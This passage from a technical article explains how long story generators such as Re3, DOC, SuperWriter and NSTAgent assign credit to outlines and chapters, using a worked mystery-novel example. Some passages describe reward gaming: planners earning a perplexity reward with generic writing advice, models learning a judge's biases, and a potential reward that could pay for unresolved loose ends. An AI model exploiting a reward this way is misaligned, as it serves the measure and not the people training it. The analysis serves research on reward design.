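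The drafter, an ordinary GPT-3 model with 175 billion parameters, then writes four passages of 256 tokens for each outline point. Because its window is so short, the system assembles a new prompt for every passage. The prompt contains descriptions of the characters most relevant to the latest passage, the outline points already covered, a summary of recent events, the current outline point, and the last passage word for word. The glove stays in the prompt until the end if the outline mentions it, but will probably drop out after a few passages if the drafter added it.

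The drafter's first attempt at a passage is often poor, so Re3 samples several candidates, typically ten. It uses simple rules to discard those with obvious faults, such as repetition or a switch to first-person narration. Two small models called rerankers score the rest, one for coherence with the previous passage and the other for relevance to the current outline point. Re3 then adds the candidate with the best scores to the story.

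Finally, Re3 checks for factual contradictions. It keeps a list of each character's attributes, such as age and occupation, and compares each new passage with the list. If they conflict, a GPT-3 editing tool tries to correct the passage. In a test on stories with known contradictions, the detector scored 0.684, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It covers only characters, so it would miss the change if the muddy glove later became clean.

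### DOC: a longer outline and a controller

DOC (Detailed Outline Control) keeps most of this procedure but drops the editing step, which had made little difference to Re3's stories. Its first innovation is to expand each top-level point of the outline into two to five sub-events, then expand those in the same way. "The detective searches the house" might become "She questions the butler" and "She notices a muddy glove in the hall".

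GPT-3 proposes ten candidates for each new event, and the system removes malformed or repetitive ones. For the first event under a heading, it picks the candidate closest in meaning to the heading. For later events, it uses a trained ordering model to pick the candidate that best fits its position in the story. Further prompts add a setting and a list of characters to each event.

DOC's drafter writes 64 tokens at a time, choosing each passage from eight candidates, and writes at most 512 tokens for each of the lowest-level events. DOC reuses Re3's two rerankers to decide when an event is finished. The drafter moves on once the sum of the rerankers' log-probabilities exceeds −0.5 and stops improving. Two probabilities of about 78%, for example, would reach that threshold.

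DOC's second innovation, the controller, acts on every token. It adapts an earlier method called FUDGE, which adds a term to the drafter's own preference for each possible next token:

$$\text{score}(y_t) = \log \pi(y_t \mid s_t) + w \log c_e(s_t, y_t).$$

Here $\pi(y_t \mid s_t)$ is the drafter's probability for the token, $c_e(s_t, y_t)$ is the controller's estimate that the passage, with this token added, fits the outline event $e$, and $w$ is the control strength.

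Suppose the event is the discovery of the glove, and the drafter gives "umbrella" a probability of 4% and "glove" 1%. The controller estimates that the passage fits the event with probability 0.4 after "umbrella" and 0.8 after "glove". With $w = 0$, "umbrella" is four times as likely as "glove". With $w = 3$, the controller multiplies the odds of "glove" against "umbrella" by $(0.8/0.4)^3 = 8$, so "glove" becomes twice as likely as "umbrella".

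DOC starts each event with $w = 0$ and raises it by 3 after every 64 tokens, up to a maximum of 10. This lets the drafter write freely at first, then steers it more strongly toward the event if it takes longer to get there.

### What the two teams trained

The two teams trained only four small models, none of which writes text:

| Trained model | Training data | What it learned to predict |
| --- | --- | --- |
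| Re3's coherence reranker | Stories from WritingPrompts, a collection of human-written fiction | Whether a passage is the real continuation or one from elsewhere |
| Re3's relevance reranker | 2,000 examples pairing WritingPrompts passages with summaries by GPT-3 | Whether the summary belongs to the passage |
| DOC's ordering model | 1,000 very short stories by GPT-3 | Whether a sentence is in its original place |
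| DOC's controller | WritingPrompts passages with summaries by GPT-3 | Whether the beginning of a passage fits a summary |

When trained with only ordinary mismatches, the controller learned to approve any passage that started roughly on topic, even if it then drifted off topic. Yang, Klein and colleagues therefore joined the beginning of a matching passage to text from another part of the same story, and trained the controller to reject the text after the join. They also made examples with a wrong beginning and a right ending, so that the controller could help a stray passage return to its topic.

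Everything else came from prompting existing models or using them as they were. OpenAI had already trained the instruction-following GPT-3 models with human feedback, but neither team trained any part of its system on ratings of finished stories. Both teams used human judgements of the stories only for evaluation. Yang, Tian and colleagues chose many prompts and thresholds by hand, so their own impressions informally influenced Re3.

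### Choosing a passage is different from training

Suppose the drafter mentions the glove in 20% of its attempts at a passage in chapter 2. Ten independent candidates have an 89% chance of including at least one that mentions it, and a good relevance reranker will choose such a candidate. This makes the finished book much more likely to have the clue. But the drafter's parameters haven't changed, so in the next book it will again mention the glove in 20% of its attempts. Using a reward to train the drafter would raise that rate.

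The scores are also local. A reranker compares a passage with the preceding text or with one outline point, so it gives a score within 256 tokens instead of after a long delay. But that score contains no information about how the book turns out. A dull passage that mentions the glove can outscore a vivid one that doesn't, and if the outline has a bad ending, the relevance reranker will still give higher scores to passages that match it.

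Like a critic, DOC's controller makes predictions from unfinished text. But it predicts whether a passage will fit a one-sentence description, not how readers will rate the finished book. It also learned from human-written fiction rather than the current model's drafts.

A trainer could use any of these scores as a shaping reward, but this would carry the same risk of changing the goal as the cliffhanger bonus. Even without training, relying too heavily on a score can make the writing worse. Yang, Klein and colleagues found that raising the control strength further made the prose increasingly repetitive and narrow.

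### What readers preferred

Yang, Tian and colleagues tested Re3 by generating stories for 100 premises and comparing them with stories of similar length from GPT-3 alone. This baseline used a rolling window, so the model continued from the premise and as much of the recent text as would fit. A second baseline added training on several hundred passages from WritingPrompts. Three Amazon Mechanical Turk workers judged each pair of stories.

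DOC compares its system with Re3 on 20 stories from each. DOC's stories averaged 3,875 words and Re3's averaged 3,810. Both systems used the same open model, OPT-175B, to write the prose. To reduce noise, annotators compared passages of 1,000 to 1,500 words that covered the same top-level outline point. The table shows the percentage of judgements that favoured each system or rated both as good.

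| Comparison | Coherent plot | Relevant to the premise (Re3 tests) or outline point (DOC tests) | Interesting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Re3 against GPT-3 | 60.0 to 45.7 | 64.0 to 44.0 | 54.3 to 45.0 |
| Re3 against GPT-3 with extra training | 60.0 to 48.7 | 65.3 to 49.3 | 53.7 to 52.7 |
| DOC against Re3 | 67.6 to 45.1 | 65.3 to 37.1 | 60.1 to 39.4 |
| DOC against OPT-175B | 80.8 to 38.0 | 78.9 to 25.4 | 69.5 to 25.4 |

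All of these differences are statistically significant except the two for how interesting Re3's stories were. The DOC annotators often disagreed, though. When they compared DOC with Re3, their agreement was between 0.15 and 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because they judged passages, their coherence scores are weak evidence of whether a story's ending fits its beginning.

Workers also thought humans wrote 83% of Re3's stories in the first comparison, compared with 74% for GPT-3 alone. Such figures depend heavily on who is judging. In preliminary tests for DOC, Mechanical Turk workers thought humans wrote 70–80% of the stories, while annotators from another company, Surge AI, thought so for only 30%.

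Both the plan and the rerankers made Re3's stories more coherent. Without the plan, stories were judged coherent 46.7% of the time, compared with 63.3% for the full system. Without the rerankers, the rate was 42.3%, compared with 56.0% for the full system. Removing the editing step made no significant difference.

In similar tests on ten DOC stories, removing either the detailed outline or the controller made passages significantly less relevant to the outline. The effects on coherence and interest were inconclusive. Passages scored 50.0% for interest with the controller and 58.8% without it, so following the plan more closely may have made the stories slightly duller.

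### When the prose ignores the plan

Yang, Tian and colleagues acknowledge that Re3's stories may not follow parts of their outlines. In the first outline point of one example, a student called Shannon travels to the 19th century and meets a man called Jaxon. But the story opens with Shannon hurrying to meet her friend Hannah, and Jaxon first appears as Hannah's fiancé. The story returns to the time-travel plot only later. The DOC paper cites this problem as a reason for adding a controller, noting that many of Re3's stories omit parts of "even their brief three-point outline". Neither paper reports how often this happens in Re3.

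Yang, Klein and colleagues measured how often the lowest-level events in DOC's outlines occurred in the text. An annotator checked whether each event occurred in its own passage or in the one just before or after. With the controller, 58.5% of events did, compared with 37.8% without it. Some events were missing because the planner had written a vague outline or included something implausible at that point in the story.

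Omissions like these make it hard to learn about a plan from the rating of the finished book. Suppose the mystery's outline calls for both the clue and the solution, and the drafter carries out each instruction independently with probability $f$. The four ratings from the original table then give an expected rating of

$$8f^2 + 6f(1-f) + 5(1-f)f + 6(1-f)^2 = 6 + 3f^2 - f.$$

An outline with neither passage leads to a 6, assuming the drafter doesn't add them on its own. The better outline is therefore worth $3f^2 - f$ points. The last column below gives the number of rated books needed, using the earlier formula $N = 16\sigma^2/\Delta^2$ with $\sigma = 1$.

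| Share of instructions the drafter carries out | Value of the better outline | Books needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 2 points | 4 |
| 58.5% | 0.44 points | 82 |
| 37.8% | 0.05 points | about 6,200 |

If $f$ were below one third, the better outline would produce worse books on average, because the drafter would too often write the solution without the clue. DOC's percentages come from short stories and may not apply to a novel. Omissions may also occur together. If the drafter always carried out either both instructions or neither, the outline would be worth $2f$, or 1.17 points at 58.5%. The mystery depends most on whether the drafter keeps linked events together, which an average over separate events doesn't measure.

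The rating can also give the outline too much credit. If the outline omits the glove but the drafter invents it and uses it well, the book gets an 8 even though its best idea wasn't in the outline.

### Outline systems after DOC

Re3 and DOC both finish the outline before the drafter starts. If the drafter then leaves the glove out of chapter 2, the outline still requires it in chapter 29. *Generating Long-form Story Using Dynamic Hierarchical Outlining with Memory-Enhancement* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with a system called DOME. DOME writes a rough five-part outline, then expands each part only after writing the story up to that point, so the detailed plan can reflect what the drafter wrote. It also stores the story's facts as short statements labelled by chapter and retrieves the relevant ones for later prompts.

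Human judges compared stories from five systems on 20 premises and gave DOME the best average rank for plot coherence, 1.44, compared with 2.43 for DOC and 2.53 for Re3. But DOME's stories averaged about 7,100 words, nearly twice as long as DOC's and Re3's, which may have affected the rankings.

Other systems changed how the planner breaks up the work. *Beyond Outlining* (2025) divides a writing task into subtasks and keeps dividing those until each is ready to carry out. *Long Story Generation via Knowledge Graph and Literary Theory* (Shi, Huang and Feng, 2025) gives the planner a memory of important earlier material and adds obstacles to the plot to make it less predictable. *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* plans stories of more than 10,000 words by expanding a premise into a synopsis, then acts, then chapters.

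Fixed outlines are still in use. According to *From Personas to Plot* (2026), a 2025 system called StoryWriter turns a fixed list of events into a chapter plan and passes the parts to its drafter one at a time. *From Personas to Plot* instead uses separate agents for the characters to build its stories, and tests them at up to 50,000–60,000 words, roughly half the length of the mystery. It evaluates only five stories at each length.

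*Planning Beyond Text* (Gu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to checking for a missing clue. Its system, PLOTTER, represents the plan as a graph whose links can mark one event as causing or foreshadowing another. Three language-model critics check the plan for problems with theme, character and plot, including missing foreshadowing, and an editor adds or changes events before the system writes any prose. Ordinary code rejects an edit if it creates a causal loop or leaves an event disconnected from the beginning or the ending. In the mystery, the plot critic could flag that nothing foreshadows the glove in chapter 29, and the editor could add an event to chapter 2.

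GPT-4.1 judged PLOTTER's scripts, at around 10,000 words, better than DOC's in most comparisons on 50 premises. When GPT-4.1 also did the writing, PLOTTER won on narrative quality in 62% of comparisons between storylines and 92% between full scripts. With DeepSeek-R1 as the writer, it won 52% and 84%. PLOTTER's lead was much smaller for storylines than for full scripts, which suggests that much of its lead came from how it turned the plan into scenes.

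Song (2026), in *A Multi-Framework Comparison of Outline Stages in Long-Form Generation with LLMs*, also found that methods that produce better outlines don't always produce better prose. Across seven methods, the rankings for outlines and for finished texts correlated at only about 0.45 to 0.58. Asking a model for the text in one step scored lowest on outlines but ranked first on one overall measure of writing quality and second on another. The evidence is weak because the writing tests used only six samples, the same model wrote and judged the texts, and the methods had to extract outlines from existing texts instead of inventing new plots.

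DOME and PLOTTER still prompt models to plan and write, and PLOTTER's critics are prompted models too. Both systems can improve the plan for the current story, but neither trains its planner on readers' ratings. If a mystery with the glove in its outline earned an 8, the planner would be no more likely to include such a clue in its next outline.

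## Training the planner and the chapter writer

A planner can learn from a mystery novel rated 8 only if the trainer treats the outline as a choice and gives it part of the credit. The trainer then divides the credit among 31 choices (one outline and 30 chapters) instead of 150,000 tokens.

### One outline and 30 chapters

Call the outline $z$ and the chapters $c_1, \dots, c_{30}$. The log-probability of the outline and the book together is

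$$\log \pi_\theta(z \mid x) + \sum_{k=1}^{30} \log \pi_\theta(c_k \mid x, z, c_1, \dots, c_{k-1}).$$

Each of these 31 terms is a sum over tokens. If the terms all have the same weight, the update is the same as if every token got equal credit. Grouping the tokens helps only if the trainer gives the outline and the chapters different amounts of credit.

Suppose the drafter follows each instruction in the outline with probability 0.585, independently of the others. This is the share of planned events that appeared in DOC's stories. The table covers a book in which the outline calls for both the muddy glove and the solution, and the drafter writes both.

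| Point in the process | Expected rating | Credit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outline with neither passage, for comparison | 6 | |
| Outline that calls for both | 6.44 | +0.44 |
| Chapter 2 plants the clue | 7.17 | +0.73 |
| Chapter 29 builds the solution on it | 8 | +0.83 |

The credits add up to the 2 points that the book gained. If the drafter leaves out the glove in chapter 2, the expected rating falls from 6.44 to about 5.4, and that chapter receives the negative credit instead of the outline.

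An outline also makes good combinations easier to find. In the earlier example, a model planted the clue in 10% of its books and independently used it in 10%, so only 1% had both. A planner that puts both into 10% of its outlines gets both into 3.4% of its books, even though this drafter often leaves out parts of the outline. Trying out ideas takes little computation at this stage, because 100 outlines of 1,000 tokens each are together shorter than one novel.

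The outline still receives credit as a whole. With two events per chapter, it has 60 lines, and one rating doesn't distinguish the effect of the line about the glove from the effect of the line about the vicar. The original problem remains, but with 60 candidates instead of 150,000.

### How many drafts an outline needs

One book is weak evidence about its outline, because the same outline can lead to a good draft or a bad one. Assume that outlines for the same premise differ in quality with a standard deviation of 0.6 rating points, and that books written from the same outline differ with a standard deviation of 0.8. The variances are 0.36 and 0.64, which add up to 1. If the drafter writes $m$ books from each outline, the share of the variance in the average ratings that comes from the outlines is

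$$\text{reliability} = \frac{0.36}{0.36 + 0.64/m}.$$

With one draft, the reliability is 0.36. If that draft scores a point above average, the best guess is that its outline is 0.36 points better than average. The values in the third column below hold if both kinds of variation follow a normal distribution.

| Drafts per outline | Reliability | Chance of ranking two random outlines correctly | Tokens per outline |
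| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.36 | 70% | 150,000 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 81% | 600,000 |
| 16 | 0.90 | 90% | 2.4 million |

Writing several drafts per outline helps a trainer choose the best of a few outlines, but when the number of novels is fixed, one draft per outline is better for teaching the planner a general habit. As calculated earlier, with one draft per outline it takes about 82 rated novels for the better outline's 0.44-point advantage to reach two standard errors. With four drafts per outline, it takes only 43 outlines but 171 novels. The extra drafts reduce the drafting noise, but they all come from the same outline, so the differences between outlines average out more slowly for a given number of novels.

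Editing an outline is more efficient than either. The trainer takes one outline, makes a second version without the two lines, and has the drafter write books from both. The rest of the outline is the same, so the only noise left comes from drafting. The comparison needs about 52 novels, but it tests only the edit the trainer thought of.

Writing several drafts per outline does help train the drafter. If each book's baseline is the average rating of the books written from the same outline, the drafter no longer gets credit for a good outline or blame for a bad one. An exact baseline cuts the variance of the drafter's weights from 1 to 0.64.

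Generating the drafts may cost less than rating them. *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* reports that its system, NSTAgent, wrote a 100,000-word story with DeepSeek-V4-Flash for about $1.32, so four drafts would cost about $5. Gurung and Lapata paid their story judges roughly £9.33 an hour. At that wage, paying someone to read a 100,000-word novel at 250 words a minute would cost about £62.

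### When the drafter is learning too

If the drafter never changes, each outline has a fixed value, the average rating of the books that the drafter would write from it. Old ratings then stay valid, and the planner's problem has only one step. But the planner learns to write for that particular drafter. When the drafter carries out each instruction with probability $f$, the outline with the clue and the solution is worth $3f^2 - f$ points. At $f = 0.3$ this is $-0.03$, so the planner correctly learns to leave both out. With a drafter at $f = 0.9$, leaving them out would be a mistake, because the same outline is worth 1.53 points.

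Training the planner and the chapter writer together lets the outlines become more ambitious as the chapter writer improves, but each can also limit what the other learns. While the chapter writer is unreliable, the planner learns to avoid plots that depend on a clue, so the chapter writer gets little practice at writing them. The same problem occurred in the earlier glove example, where training made the solution rarer because so few books had planted the glove as a clue.

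A trainer could start by teaching the drafter to follow outlines. Checking whether chapter 2 mentions a glove, for example, requires only chapter 2, so the drafter can get feedback as soon as the chapter is written. But a drafter that follows a bad outline writes a bad book, so the trainer would have to switch to ratings once $f$ was high enough.

While the chapter writer is still changing, the safest comparison is between outlines that the same version turned into books. If the chapter writer improves enough to raise ratings by half a point between two batches, every outline in the second batch looks half a point better.

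### Passing the final score back to the outline

*SuperWriter* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write an outline, then a draft, then a refined version. Each stage gets credit based on the scores of finished texts.

Wu and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-7B to imitate GPT-4o at each stage. GPT-4o generated responses to 4,000 requests from real users, in the roles of several writers and editors, and the records of this process became the training data. Some complete records, including GPT-4o's notes to itself, were longer than 100,000 tokens. Training on each stage separately kept every example under 32,000 tokens.

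In the next phase, the model writes five outlines for each request, four drafts from each outline and three refined versions of each draft. A judge model, QwQ-32B, scores each of the resulting 60 texts three times on six criteria that suit the request. The top sixth of the texts receive a reward of +2, the next sixth +1, the middle third 0, the next sixth −1 and the bottom sixth −2. Averaging passes these rewards back up the tree. If $r_{ijk}$ is the reward for refined version $k$ of draft $j$ from outline $i$, then

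$$\hat{r}_{ij} = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{k} r_{ijk}, \qquad \hat{r}_i = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{j} \hat{r}_{ij}.$$

The first formula gives the credit for a draft, and the second gives the credit for an outline. Wu and colleagues call the procedure Monte Carlo tree search, but that name usually refers to methods that search the most promising options more. Their tree has a fixed shape, so the procedure is closer to the branching described earlier, with branch points only at the start and between stages.

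The model learns from pairs of better and worse texts. At the outline stage, the trainer pairs the best outline with each of the two worst. For each of the two best outlines, it pairs the best draft with the worst, and then the best refined version of that best draft with the worst. On the natural reading of the paper's notation, 60 finished texts yield six pairs. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) then minimises

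$$-\log\,\mathrm{logistic}\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right]\right),$$

where $y^+$ is the better text, $y^-$ is the worse one, $x$ is the input to that stage, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this phase. The logistic function turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how far the model may move from its starting point. The effect is to make the better text more likely relative to the worse one, without a critic or a separately trained reward model.

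This reward comes from the finished text, so it can credit a clue that does nothing for chapter 2 by itself. If outlines with both the glove and the solution lead to better books, they tend to become $y^+$. All the lines of an outline share one preference, and so do all the tokens of a draft. The method credits the glove as part of a good outline, but it doesn't separate chapter 2's contribution from those of the other 29 chapters.

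Converting scores to ranks changes the goal a little. Suppose half the books from one outline score 10 and half score 5, while every book from another outline scores about 7. The first outline has the higher average, 7.5, but the two outlines receive about the same credit because the first outline's books take the top and bottom of the ranking and the second's take the middle.

Each outline's score averages 12 texts, but these come from only four drafts. If refinement changes little, the score's reliability is about 0.69 under the earlier assumptions, no matter how many refined versions each draft has. Choosing the highest- and lowest-scoring outlines partly makes up for this. With five outlines and four drafts each, the true quality of these two outlines would differ by about 1.2 points on average, in favor of the higher-scoring one.

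For the mystery, one premise would require generating 20 drafts and 60 refined novels, or 12 million tokens if refinement rewrites the whole book. The judge would have to read 27 million tokens to score each refined novel three times.

On WritingBench, SuperWriter's model averaged 8.51, compared with 7.43 for the standard instruction-trained model of the same size and 8.55 for the much larger DeepSeek-R1. It scored lower than DeepSeek-R1 on literature and art (8.2 vs. 8.6) and on meeting length requirements (6.3 vs. 8.7). Wu and colleagues say their ablations show that the staged preference training was effective. But the gain of about one point over the standard model also includes what the model learned by imitating GPT-4o.

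The three-stage workflow may not help much on its own. In Song's comparison, it scored highest on one measure of writing quality, but on another it scored 0.23 points lower than writing the text in one step.

### Ratings of complete stories

Other projects have also used reinforcement learning on ratings of complete stories, but the stories were very short. In *Once Upon a Time* (2025), a teacher model rated small language models' stories from 0 to 3 for readability, coherence and creativity, and PPO trained the models on the combined score plus a bonus for length. The stories had at most 100 tokens. One training run used 331,200 stories, or at most about 33 million tokens. The same amount of text would make only about 220 mysteries, each with one rating.

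*Retell, Reward, Repeat* (2026) trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to retell short stories with a change to the plot. An AI judge rewarded them for a logical and complete sequence of events, and they did better on those criteria than models that learned from examples. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) trained a reward model to compare two continuations of the same story and explain which is better, then used it to guide a story-writing model. A judge that compares two versions of chapter 2 might have no basis for preferring the one with the glove.

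None of these projects trained a model on ratings of complete novels, though AI companies may have done so without publishing the results.

### Rewarding a plan for predicting a published chapter

Gurung and Lapata don't use ratings. They give a model information about a published novel and have it write a detailed plan for the next chapter. They reward the model if its plan makes the real next chapter easier to predict.

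The information includes a sketch of the whole story, a summary of the chapters so far, notes on three main characters, the previous chapter and a short synopsis of the next one. The model reasons about this material before writing its plan. A frozen copy of the starting model then measures how well it can predict the author's chapter $y$ from the information $x$, with and without the plan $a$. The measure is perplexity,

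$$\mathrm{PPL}(y) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t} \log p(y_t)\right),$$

where $p(y_t)$ is the probability that the frozen model gives to the author's next token. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. The plan's improvement is

$$I = 100 \times \left[1 - \frac{\mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x, a)}{\mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

The reward is 0 when $I$ is below 0.05%, 0.5 from there to 1%, 0.9 from 1% to 2%, and 1 at 2% or more. Because $I$ is an average over a whole chapter, even small values matter. An improvement of 1% makes a 2,500-token chapter about 80 billion times as likely. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter model's plans made predictions slightly worse, with an average improvement of −0.06%. The low first threshold therefore let GRPO start with some nonzero rewards.

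Gurung and Lapata divided their 30 books into 22 for training (1,004 chapters), four for validation (162) and four for testing (181). They tested the plans by having the frozen model write chapters from them. People who work in creative writing compared these with chapters from other set-ups, for five chapters from each test book. The table shows their overall preferences for the 7-billion-parameter model.

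| Trained planner compared with | Wins | Ties | Losses | Preference without ties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The same planner before training | 11 | 3 | 6 | 64.7% |
| No detailed plan | 13 | 3 | 4 | 76.5% |
| A model trained to imitate the published chapters | 18 | 0 | 2 | 90.0% |

The first row is the most direct test of the reward, but it includes only 17 judgements that weren't ties. If the judges had no preference, 11 or more wins out of 17 would happen about 17% of the time. The imitation model was a weak opponent because it often repeated itself. In early tests, judges almost always preferred the author's real chapter to anything the models wrote.

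The improvement $I$ also correlated with the judges' preferences, but only at 0.33 over 60 comparisons. This suggests that the reward measures something readers care about, but the correlation is too weak for the reward to replace their judgement.

This reward trains the planner to help predict what a particular author wrote. The training doesn't use ratings of finished books. The reward also isn't a potential, so no later term cancels it. Training this way might still be a useful first stage before training on ratings, since an imperfect goal does less harm if another one later replaces it.

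The reward can nevertheless credit a clue immediately. Suppose the mystery is a published novel and the synopsis of chapter 2 doesn't mention the muddy glove. A plan that mentions it might raise the chapter's total log-probability by 10, mostly in the forty tokens about the glove. Averaged over 5,000 tokens, this is an improvement of 0.2%, which earns a reward of 0.5. The planner can be rewarded before it reaches chapter 29 because the author already knew the ending when choosing the clue.

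The same reward penalises a good alternative. If the author had used a torn letter, a plan with a glove would probably make the real chapter less likely and earn nothing, even if the glove would have led to a better book. The credit also depends on the author's habits rather than the model's, so a model that uses one planted clue in ten would get the same credit as one that uses nearly all of them. If the synopsis already mentions the glove, repeating it in the plan earns little, because the frozen model can get it from the synopsis.

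The training data contained few such opening clues and final solutions because Gurung and Lapata left out the first two and last two chapters of each book. In a 30-chapter mystery, that removes chapters 2 and 29.

### Generic advice and shorter reasoning

A follow-up, *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata, 2025), found that the original reward led planners to produce repetitive reasoning and generic writing advice, such as that the chapter should be interesting. Planners could earn the reward with such advice because it can make almost any published chapter slightly easier to predict.

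Their remedy subtracts half of the improvement that the plan brings to a random chapter $c'$ from another book:

$$R = I(\text{real next chapter}) - 0.5\, I(c').$$

If generic advice makes both chapters 1% easier to predict, it now earns 0.5 instead of 1, while a specific plan that makes only the right chapter 1% easier to predict still earns 1. Generic advice would earn nothing if the reward subtracted the full improvement on the wrong chapter instead of half of it. After training with the new reward, the ratio of distinct words to total words in the plans was 0.136, compared with 0.046 for the old reward.

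The paper is mainly about how much computation reasoning takes. Its method, LiteReason, lets the model replace some of its written reasoning with *latent* reasoning, in which the model feeds vectors back into itself without turning them into words. A small added network produces these vectors. The policy gradient applies only to the words, so the vectors don't count as choices and receive no credit.

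| Planner | Reward $R$ on test chapters | Average tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 0.067 | 832 |
| After ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.666 | 721 |
| LiteReason | 0.478 | 193 |

LiteReason achieved 69% of the improvement with about a quarter of the tokens, and roughly halved the number generated during training. Human judges ranked the chapters from ordinary reinforcement learning first and LiteReason's second, again with 20 comparisons for each pair of methods.

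For the mystery, planning 30 chapters with 528 fewer tokens each would save only about 16,000 tokens, roughly a tenth of the novel's length. Latent reasoning reduces the tokens needed to produce each plan, but it doesn't make the credit assigned to it more accurate.

### Rewarding one chapter at a time

NSTAgent comes closest to training the chapter writer of a full novel, although its main version involves no training. The model writes an outline and then one chapter at a time, updating structured notes after each chapter. The notes describe the characters, past events and *future requirements*, which are plot elements that later chapters still have to resolve, such as a planted clue.

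These notes are meant to keep a model from forgetting its own set-ups. In one 20,000-word story, NSTAgent resolved all 16 requirements it had recorded. In the closing chapters of 100,000-word stories by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a judge model found 7.2 contradictions per 10,000 words with these notes, compared with 11.8 for a system that rewrites a summary after every chapter. But a mistake in the notes can spread. In a horror story, the model renamed a bishop partway through and recorded the new name, so later chapters used the new name too.

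In an appendix to the paper, the researchers tested whether reinforcement learning can improve the model that writes the chapters and keeps the notes. They used a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B, and 256 premises with outlines for stories of 10,000 to 100,000 words. The untrained model wrote the first nine chapters of each story, and they saved the draft after each one. During training, the model started from one of these drafts, or from the beginning, and wrote only the next chapter. GRPO compared eight versions of that chapter, and each training step used 32 different starting points.

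The reward for a chapter $c$ with a target length of $w$ words is

$$R = \mathbb{1}\big[\,0.8w \le |c| \le 1.2w\,\big]\left(\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{C + Q}{2} + \frac{1}{2}S\right).$$

The first factor is 1 if the length is within 20% of the target and 0 otherwise. Judge models score the chapter's consistency with earlier chapters ($C$), its writing quality ($Q$) and the accuracy of the updated notes ($S$), each from 0 to 1. The notes count for half of the reward and writing quality for a quarter. A chapter also earns nothing if the model fails to submit it and its notes correctly.

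The researchers evaluated the model on 20 prompts for 10,000-word stories, using the same outlines each time:

| Training steps | Contradictions per 10,000 words | Writing quality (1–10) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 15.6 | 4.80 |
| 16 | 16.8 | 4.60 |
| 32 | 14.4 | 4.86 |
| 48 | 12.1 | 5.20 |

Contradictions fell by 22% after 32 steps with little change. According to the paper, this was a single training run with one model, the checkpoint comparison used the same 20 prompts, and the results don't establish an improvement for longer stories.

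Here too, the reward is not the rating of a finished book. The model never continues the story past the chapter being rewarded, so later events can't affect that chapter's credit. The reward is also not a potential, because each chapter keeps its reward whatever happens at the end. The goal is a series of chapters that are each consistent, well written and accurately recorded.

This goal does not reward planting a clue, as Chapter 2 shows. Two versions of the chapter could be equally well written and contradict nothing, with the muddy glove in only one of them. If the model records the glove as a future requirement, both versions can earn the same reward, say 0.825 with $C = 0.8$, $Q = 0.7$ and $S = 0.9$. If it forgets to record the glove and $S$ drops to 0.7, the version with the glove earns only 0.725. Until the model keeps reliable notes, it may learn to favor chapters that set up nothing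 for later, because they are the easiest to record.

The reward could help more with the solution. In chapter 29, the model has a reminder of the glove in the notes, and the judge of the notes checks that each requirement marked as resolved has a real payoff. Training on late chapters might therefore make the model more likely to use a clue it has planted. But the saved drafts stop after nine chapters, so the model never practises writing past chapter 10. It would practise endings only in the shortest stories, which have about ten chapters.

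To measure the glove's effect on the finished book, the trainer could continue all eight versions of chapter 2 to the end and rate the results, but that would take 1.16 million tokens instead of 40,000. Adding a final rating to the chapter rewards takes less work, because each novel then needs only one rating, but the result depends on how the two are weighted. An increase of 0.1 in the average chapter reward adds 3 points over 30 chapters, while the clue and the solution together add only 2.

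The list of future requirements could also serve as a potential. A trainer might give 0.5 points whenever a chapter adds a requirement and deduct all these points when the book ends, as with the cliffhanger bonus. Chapter 2 would then get immediate credit for the glove. This is safe only if training counts the deduction. A trainer that looks one chapter ahead, as in the NSTAgent experiment, would give the model 0.5 points for every loose end it opened and never penalize it for leaving them unresolved.

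## How much a rating of a whole book can tell

Every method of assigning credit takes the final rating as the quantity to maximise. But a rating is a measurement, and readers and judge models both make errors. Let $R(y)$ now stand for the average rating that the intended readers would give the novel $y$. The trainer receives

$$\tilde R(y) = R(y) + b(y) + \epsilon.$$

The noise $\epsilon$ differs each time someone rates the book and averages zero. The bias $b(y)$ is an error that the judge would repeat every time, such as an extra half point for flowery prose. The policy gradient then has two parts:

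$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[\tilde R] = \nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[R] + \nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[b].$$

The noise averages to zero whatever the model wrote, so it drops out of the expected rating, but the bias stays. A token's advantage, computed from the judge's ratings, is therefore its true advantage plus the amount by which the token raises the expected bias. A perfect critic would compute that sum exactly, so better credit assignment also makes the model learn the judge's mistakes faster.

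A bias in the ratings does harm only if it differs between the books a model might write. If a strict judge takes a point off every novel, the baseline falls by a point too, so each novel's rating relative to the baseline stays the same.

### More books or more readers

The earlier figure of 178 books for a clue worth 0.3 points is based on ratings having a standard deviation of 1 from all other causes. If the judge's noise is as large as the real variation between books, the variance doubles, and so does the number of books needed, to about 356.

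The trainer could instead ask several readers to rate each book. With $k$ independent readers the variance is $1 + 1/k$, so using four readers per book reduces the number of books needed to 222 but raises the number of ratings to 889. If writing a book costs $c_w$ and each rating costs $c_r$, the cheapest number of readers per book is about $k = \sqrt{c_w/c_r}$. At the prices given earlier, about \$1.32 to generate a long story and £62 to have someone read it, one reader per book is best. If a judge model could rate a book for a ninth of the cost of writing it, three ratings per book would be best.

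Averaging several ratings works only when their errors are independent. Averaging four ratings from the same judge model reduces the random variation between them, but not the mistakes the model makes every time.

### Judging 600 published novels

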